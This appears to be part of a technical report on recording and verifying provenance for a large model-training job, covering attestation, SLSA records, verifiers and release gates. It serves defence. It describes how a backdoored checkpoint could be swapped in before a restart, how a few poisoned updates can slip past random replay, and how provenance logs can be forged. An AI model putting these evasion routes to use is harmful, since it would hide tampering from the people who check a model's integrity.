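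There is less evidence about multiple GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) tested a Blackwell machine with eight GPUs, on which two confidential tenants with four GPUs each passed GPU attestation at the same time. The tests did not cover computation on all eight GPUs together, or the collective operations in which GPUs combine their results, which a training job uses at every step. They also did not compare NVLink's speed with and without encryption.

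The same tests showed a possible bottleneck between machines. Two GPUs exchanged data over encrypted NVLink at about 510 gigabytes a second, roughly a hundred times as fast as the protected link between the virtual machine and its GPU. If traffic between the 64 machines had to pass through that slower link, a job could spend much of its time waiting. The paper studies models that answer users' requests, not training, so a training team would need to measure this for itself.

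Work on Kubernetes addresses which machine runs what. *C8s* (2026) describes a cluster in which each machine's report combines evidence from its CPU and GPUs, and a central service verifies both. The machines connect through raTLS, a version of TLS that includes attestation evidence. But Kubernetes moves, replaces and adds pods, while an attestation quote covers one machine at one time. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) argues that existing systems haven't fully solved the problem of linking these quotes to changing pods.

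For the pretraining job, the signing service could build on these designs. It would check a combined report from each of the 64 machines before giving that machine a credential for the job's network, and repeat the check for every replacement machine and every restart. The provenance would list the reports or their digests. This would keep machines with the wrong software out of the job, but the training code could still misbehave on all 64.

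### Protecting a smaller part of the system

A company that can't attest every GPU can still protect the signing service, which needs no GPU and so fits in one confidential virtual machine. The company could publish the service's code, and customers could use attestation to check that only that code has access to the signing key. The service's administrators could then no longer use the key to sign records they made up. But they or the cluster's administrators could still send the service false reports about the job, so a validly signed record may contain false information.

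Another approach has a small trusted program check some of the work done by untrusted GPUs. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes such a system for GPUs without a confidential mode. A protected environment on the CPU holds the model, the optimizer's state and the checking code. It sends the heavy calculations to the GPU, then recomputes a random sample of them. The system is meant for training with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what a model reveals about any one example, but the same division of work would suit provenance too.

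Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, rely on software instead of special hardware, and treat the trainer as the attacker. Their system works in three steps:

1. At every update, it records a compact fingerprint of the model's weights, a hash of the optimizer's state and hashes of the data. Each entry links to the one before it, so nobody can later remove an update unnoticed.
2. It replays randomly chosen updates and compares the results with the record.
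3. A verifier checks the finished record, and can ask whether a particular example was in the training data.

Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, including runs on several machines. For the 2-billion-parameter model, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The same slowdown would add as much as 5.7 days to the pretraining job, more than Atlas's 8% would, but a customer would need to trust the company's administrators less. Cryptographically proving every update would take far longer. Liu and Sharma cite one such method that needs just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If that time grew in proportion to size, a model with 400 billion parameters could need up to 11 hours for each update.

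To achieve these savings, the practical version of the system relies on an obfuscated program, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't imitate it or extract its code. They also assume the attacker has "full user-level control" over training, which describes a researcher better than an engineer with root access. A regulator who suspects the whole company would have to decide whether the company's best engineers could defeat the obfuscation.

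Random replay is also more likely to catch tampering when it affects many updates. If replay were the only check and covered 1% of updates, it would have a better than 99% chance of catching someone who tampered with 500 updates, but only about a 10% chance of catching someone who tampered with 10. A backdoor that takes just a few poisoned updates is therefore harder to catch, and a verifier worried about one should ask for a higher replay rate and expect the company to pay for the extra GPU time.

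## Writing and checking the provenance for one training job

Suppose the company runs its own Slurm scheduler on 64 machines rented from a cloud provider, and the pretraining job runs on the locked-down release partition. A release service submits the job, and a signing service on the company's premises writes and signs the provenance. The job starts on November 1, 2026, stops eight times because of machine failures, and finishes on December 1 with its 720th hourly checkpoint.

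Each restart begins a new attempt with its own record, so this job produces nine records. The batch script has to set torchrun's restart limit to zero so that Slurm handles every recovery and the controller can report each one to the signing service.

### The finished record

This is the record of the ninth attempt. SLSA provenance is JSON, but this listing leaves out the punctuation and fixed headers and shortens the digests.

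```
subject
  pretrain-7/final            sha256 9c1f...
buildType                     https://build.lab.example/types/slurm-pretrain/v1
externalParameters
  repository                  git.lab.example/pretrain
  tag                         release-7
  config                      configs/release.yaml
internalParameters
  partition                   release
  machines                    gpu[001-064]
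  timeLimit                   30 days
  sessionLogs                 64 of 64 machines, no gaps
resolvedDependencies
  source code                 gitCommit 7be0...
  container image             sha256 41aa...
  dataset file list           sha256 d93e...
  pretrain-7/resume-08        sha256 5b72...
builder.id                    https://build.lab.example/platforms/slurm-release/v1
metadata
  invocationId                release/48213/2026-10-30T09:15:00Z/attempt-9
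  startedOn                   2026-11-28T04:00:00Z
  finishedOn                  2026-12-01T18:00:00Z
```

| Field | Who supplies the value | Could the tenant have altered it? |
|---|---|---|
| subject | The ranks hash their pieces; the signing service assembles the list and assigns the name | The digests, yes; the name, no |
| buildType | The signing service, as a fixed value | No |
| externalParameters | The release service, from the request it received | The researcher chose them but can't change them after submission |
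| internalParameters | Slurm's controller and database, and recorders on the machines | Not without root on a machine |
| resolvedDependencies: code and image | The release service, which fetches both | No |
| resolvedDependencies: dataset | The platform, from its own read-only copy | Not the digest, but the code could read other data if the network let it |
| resolvedDependencies: starting checkpoint | A platform component that hashes the files before the ranks load them | No |
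| builder.id | The signing service's settings | No |
| metadata | The controller's reports | No |

The researcher supplied only three values. The configuration file at that tag fixes the image, the dataset, the number of machines and the learning-rate schedule. Many teams instead generate a batch script on a laptop and submit it, so the script's template can't be identified from the cluster. SLSA treats that step as a separate build on an untrusted workstation and recommends that the platform read the configuration directly from version control. The release service does this by fetching the tag and generating the script itself.

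The invocationId is long because a job number alone doesn't uniquely identify a run. A requeued job keeps its number, so several runs can share it. According to Debian's older copy of Slurm's accounting manual, numbers can also repeat if a site resets them, and a search by number then returns only the most recent job. An auditor who looks up job 48213 a year later might therefore find someone else's job.

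Nobody interfered with this run, so the record lists no interventions. If somebody had, the signing service would have added an "interventions" entry to the external parameters. SLSA also lets platforms define extension fields, but a verifier ignores extension fields it doesn't recognize, while it should reject unrecognized external parameters. Another company's verifier could therefore miss a shell session recorded in an extension field.

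A missing entry is still ambiguous because SLSA treats an empty list the same as no list, so the record would look identical if nobody had monitored the machines. The sessionLogs line removes the ambiguity by recording how many machines sent complete logs.

### The page behind builder.id

The builder.id is an address, and SLSA recommends that it lead to documentation on five points. The page for this cluster could cover them as follows.

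| Point | What the page would state |
|---|---|
| Scope | Inside the platform: the release partition, Slurm's controller, database, node daemons and plugins, the release and signing services, checkpoint storage, the infrastructure team, and the cloud provider that runs the hosts. Outside it: the training code, torchrun, PyTorch and the research partition |
| Claimed level | Build L3, from a self-assessment that the page links to |
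| Accuracy and completeness | External parameters are complete, including edits and shells. Dependencies cover the code, image, dataset and starting checkpoint |
| Fields from the tenant's code | None, apart from the checkpoint digests |
| Extension fields | None |

A builder.id of "Slurm" would settle none of these points. Under SLSA, the builder.id alone is meant to determine the Build level, so a verifier would have to give the same level to the release partition, the research partition and a student's laptop with Slurm installed.

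SignPath, a code-signing service, includes the system where the build originated, the Build level and the SLSA version in its identifiers. One example identifies GitHub at L3 under SLSA 1.1. Naming GitHub may be enough because one company runs it, but an identifier for Slurm would also have to name the company and the cluster. The level in the identifier is only a claim, which the verifier still has to assess.

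If the company moves the partition to another cloud provider, the trusted set changes and the platform needs a new builder.id. The old page should stay online as long as anyone uses a model whose record points to it.

### The verifier's procedure

The deployment team receives the final checkpoint and nine records. Its verifier works through these steps:

1. It checks the signature on every record.
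2. It looks up each pair of signer and builder.id in its list of assessed platforms. The team's policy requires L3, so an unlisted pair fails.
3. It compares the build type and external parameters with the expected values and rejects any parameter it doesn't recognize.
4. It hashes the final checkpoint and compares the digest with the subject of the ninth record. The starting checkpoint in that record must match the subject of the eighth, and so on back to the first attempt, the only one that may lack a starting checkpoint.
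5. It compares the code, image and dataset digests in all nine records with the approved ones.
6. It decides what to do about missing evidence.

A policy for trained models should require the dependency checks that SLSA leaves optional, because without them nothing links the nine records to one another.

The researchers and the deployment team can agree on the expected values for step 3 before the run, in a file that takes two people to change. One of SLSA's suggestions is to accept the first version of a package and flag later changes, but a company that trains a large model once a year has little to compare. *SciCheck* (2026), which presents a system for checking the integrity of training, objects that provenance systems cannot demand a fixed training procedure, because researchers search for the right one as they go. That objection is fair for experiments, but by the time of a release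 run the team has normally chosen a procedure, and the expectations can include a range for planned adjustments.

Step 4 can go wrong because the checkpoint contains the optimizer's state, which the deployed model doesn't need. If the deployment team removes that state, the digest changes, so the conversion needs its own provenance that lists the checkpoint as a dependency.

### Missing evidence and release gates

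Engineers can, in principle, recreate a compiler's lost build log by repeating the build. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that nobody can reconstruct training provenance this way, so engineers can recover a missing record only from reports that the signing service saved during the run.

Tan and colleagues proposed a release gate in March 2026 that can allow, quarantine or block a model. People can examine a quarantined model but not deploy it. A policy for the pretraining job could apply these decisions as follows.

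| What the verifier finds | Decision | What could change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| A signature fails, or the signer may not sign for that builder.id | Block | A valid record from the right signer |
| A parameter or digest differs from the expected value | Block | A reviewed change to the expectations |
| One attempt has no record | Quarantine | A late record from the signing service's saved reports |
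| The session logs have a gap | Quarantine | The missing logs, or a return to a checkpoint from before the gap |
| The dataset digest is missing | Quarantine | A digest from the platform's copy, but not from the researcher's own logs |

The gate Tan and colleagues propose checks a model before it enters a training or deployment environment. It restricts file formats, verifies signatures and provenance where they exist, scans for malicious code, and can use results from sandbox tests. It keeps an audit record of every decision. Besides training claims, it checks release claims, such as whether the model contains custom code and which permissions it needs. Tan and colleagues don't assume trustworthy provenance is always available, so the gate quarantines a model with too little evidence.

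The example given for the gate is a checkpoint that a team downloads from a public hub. The checkpoint has no signing identity, and its format can run code while loading. The gate quarantines it and lists what is missing and how to fix it. Suspicious behavior in a sandbox would change the decision from quarantine to block. The example covers only missing claims, so it doesn't show how the gate would handle a false claim about training. A record with a valid signature and a forged dataset digest might well pass.

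The paper reports no measurements, but it describes planned tests with malicious packages, malicious files from model hubs and backdoored checkpoints. The coverage score would be the share of attack steps that trigger at least one policy. A gate that quarantined every model could get a perfect score, so the planned count of false alarms on clean models is just as important.

In *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026) study a related problem, when a team may reuse old test results for a new version of a model. A gate that checked little more than signatures stopped three of the nine manipulations and faults they tried. It accepted, for example, a robustness test that the model team had signed for itself. Their full gate stopped eight, because it also checked who was authorized to sign, which versions the evidence described and how old that evidence was.

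The ninth case, a changed input that the policy had never listed, passed every gate. Such omissions are common. In 714 public machine-learning pipelines, 54% of the stages that ran Python code did not declare some of the local code they used. The pretraining job's record avoids this problem for code because it names a commit of the whole repository. Data and settings from elsewhere could still be missing from the record, which is a good reason to block the job's network access.

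These results are limited because Mukhopadhyay and Nalla designed both the gate and the manipulations, and they assume that authorized signers report truthfully. The pipelines were also small, with a median of four stages. Checking took about 42 microseconds per record, so hashing the weights would take almost all the time needed to verify the pretraining job.

When a model passes, the deployment team can sign a verification summary, a short SLSA attestation that records the verifier, the policy, the result and the level. The format is meant partly to let producers keep build details confidential. A customer would receive the summary without the names of the datasets, but would have to trust the company's verifier as well as its platform.

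### A time limit edited in the queue

After the eighth failure, Slurm returns the job to the queue, and its settings can be edited again. An operator means to set the time limit to 30 days (30-00:00:00) but types 30:00:00, which Slurm reads as 30 hours. The ninth attempt needs 86 hours, so Slurm stops it 56 hours early, at checkpoint 664.

In *Decreasing time limit of running jobs (notification)*, Syed (2023) reported the same mistake on a running job. His team typed 16 hours instead of 16 days, and Slurm killed the job without a notification. Editing queued jobs is also routine. The University of Manchester's *Deleting or Modifying Jobs (Slurm)* has instructions for holding a waiting job and changing its limit.

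What the record contains depends on where the signing service gets the limit:

- If it copies the limit from the original request, the record states 30 days and is false.
- If it reads Slurm's job details at the end, the record correctly states 30 hours but hides the edit. The sample output in ODU's *Slurm job inspect modify* (2023), a help page from Old Dominion University, has one field for the time limit and none for earlier values.
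- If the submit plugin reports each edit, the record can show both values, the time and the operator's ID as an intervention.

SLSA allows a platform to leave a deadline out of the provenance if careful analysis shows that it has no security impact. That exemption suits a compiler, which usually produces nothing if it runs out of time. A training job that runs out of time leaves a usable checkpoint, so its deadline can determine which weights the company releases.

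The signing service can prevent the mistake from reaching deployment by naming a checkpoint "final" only if Slurm reports the job as completed. In this case it would name the checkpoint "resume-09", and the verifier, which expects a final checkpoint, would reject it.

### A shell opened on day 12

On November 12, an infrastructure engineer opens a root shell on one machine to investigate a slow GPU. The engineer connects over SSH, so the provenance record omits the shell if the signing service reads only Slurm's database. The company's own logs might also miss a shell opened through the cloud provider's remote-access software. SLSA's draft *build env track basics* recommends that the control plane check that this software is off.

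L2 allows external parameters to be incomplete, so the record meets the requirements despite the omission. L3 requires them to be complete, so the omission makes the record false even if the engineer changed nothing. If the engineer altered the weights in memory, the record is false at either level.

To show the shell session, the provenance record needs an intervention entry that lists the machine, the engineer, the approver, the start and end times, and the digest of the session transcript. The access system and the session recorder on the machine can supply these details. The verifier then rejects the checkpoint unless its expectations allow approved repairs.

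If a rejection comes at the end of the run, the last checkpoint from before November 12 is 19 days old, and repeating those days would take about 233,000 GPU-hours, or 63% of the planned run. If the verifier instead checks the signing service's reports every day, the company loses at most about a day of training, roughly 12,000 GPU-hours.

### A checkpoint replaced before a restart

A machine fails on November 20. Before the job restarts, someone with write access to the checkpoint folder replaces the newest checkpoint with a backdoored one under the same name, and all 512 ranks load it.

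A record that lists only the checkpoint's path does not show that the checkpoint was swapped. A record that also lists the digest can be worse, because the signing service may copy the digest from the previous attempt's record without checking the files. The new record then falsely lists the genuine checkpoint as the starting point, the chain of nine records is unbroken, and the verifier accepts the model.

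If a platform component instead hashes the files before the ranks load them, the backdoored checkpoint's digest doesn't match the previous record. The platform can then reject the checkpoint, so the rest of the run isn't wasted on it. If the platform only records the digest, the verifier finds the mismatch in step 4.

Checkpoint storage resembles a build cache because a later attempt reuses files from an earlier one. SLSA's rule for caches would suit it. Under that rule, either only the control plane can write to the storage, or every entry has its own L3 provenance.

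The record can cover all 720 checkpoints with very little data. *SciCheck* commits the checkpoints from each epoch (one pass through the training data) to a ledger as a single Merkle root. A program computes the root by hashing the checkpoints' digests in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. With 720 checkpoints, anyone could later show that one of them was in the set by supplying about 10 other hashes.

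A Merkle root doesn't show that the digests are genuine. In proof-of-learning, an older method, the trainer logs checkpoints and the verifier repeats part of the training to compare results. *SciCheck* recounts that researchers later showed an adversary could fabricate a log that passes this test with less work than honest training takes. A list of digests that the research team compiles after the run is also weak evidence, because the team has had 30 days to prepare a consistent set of false ones.
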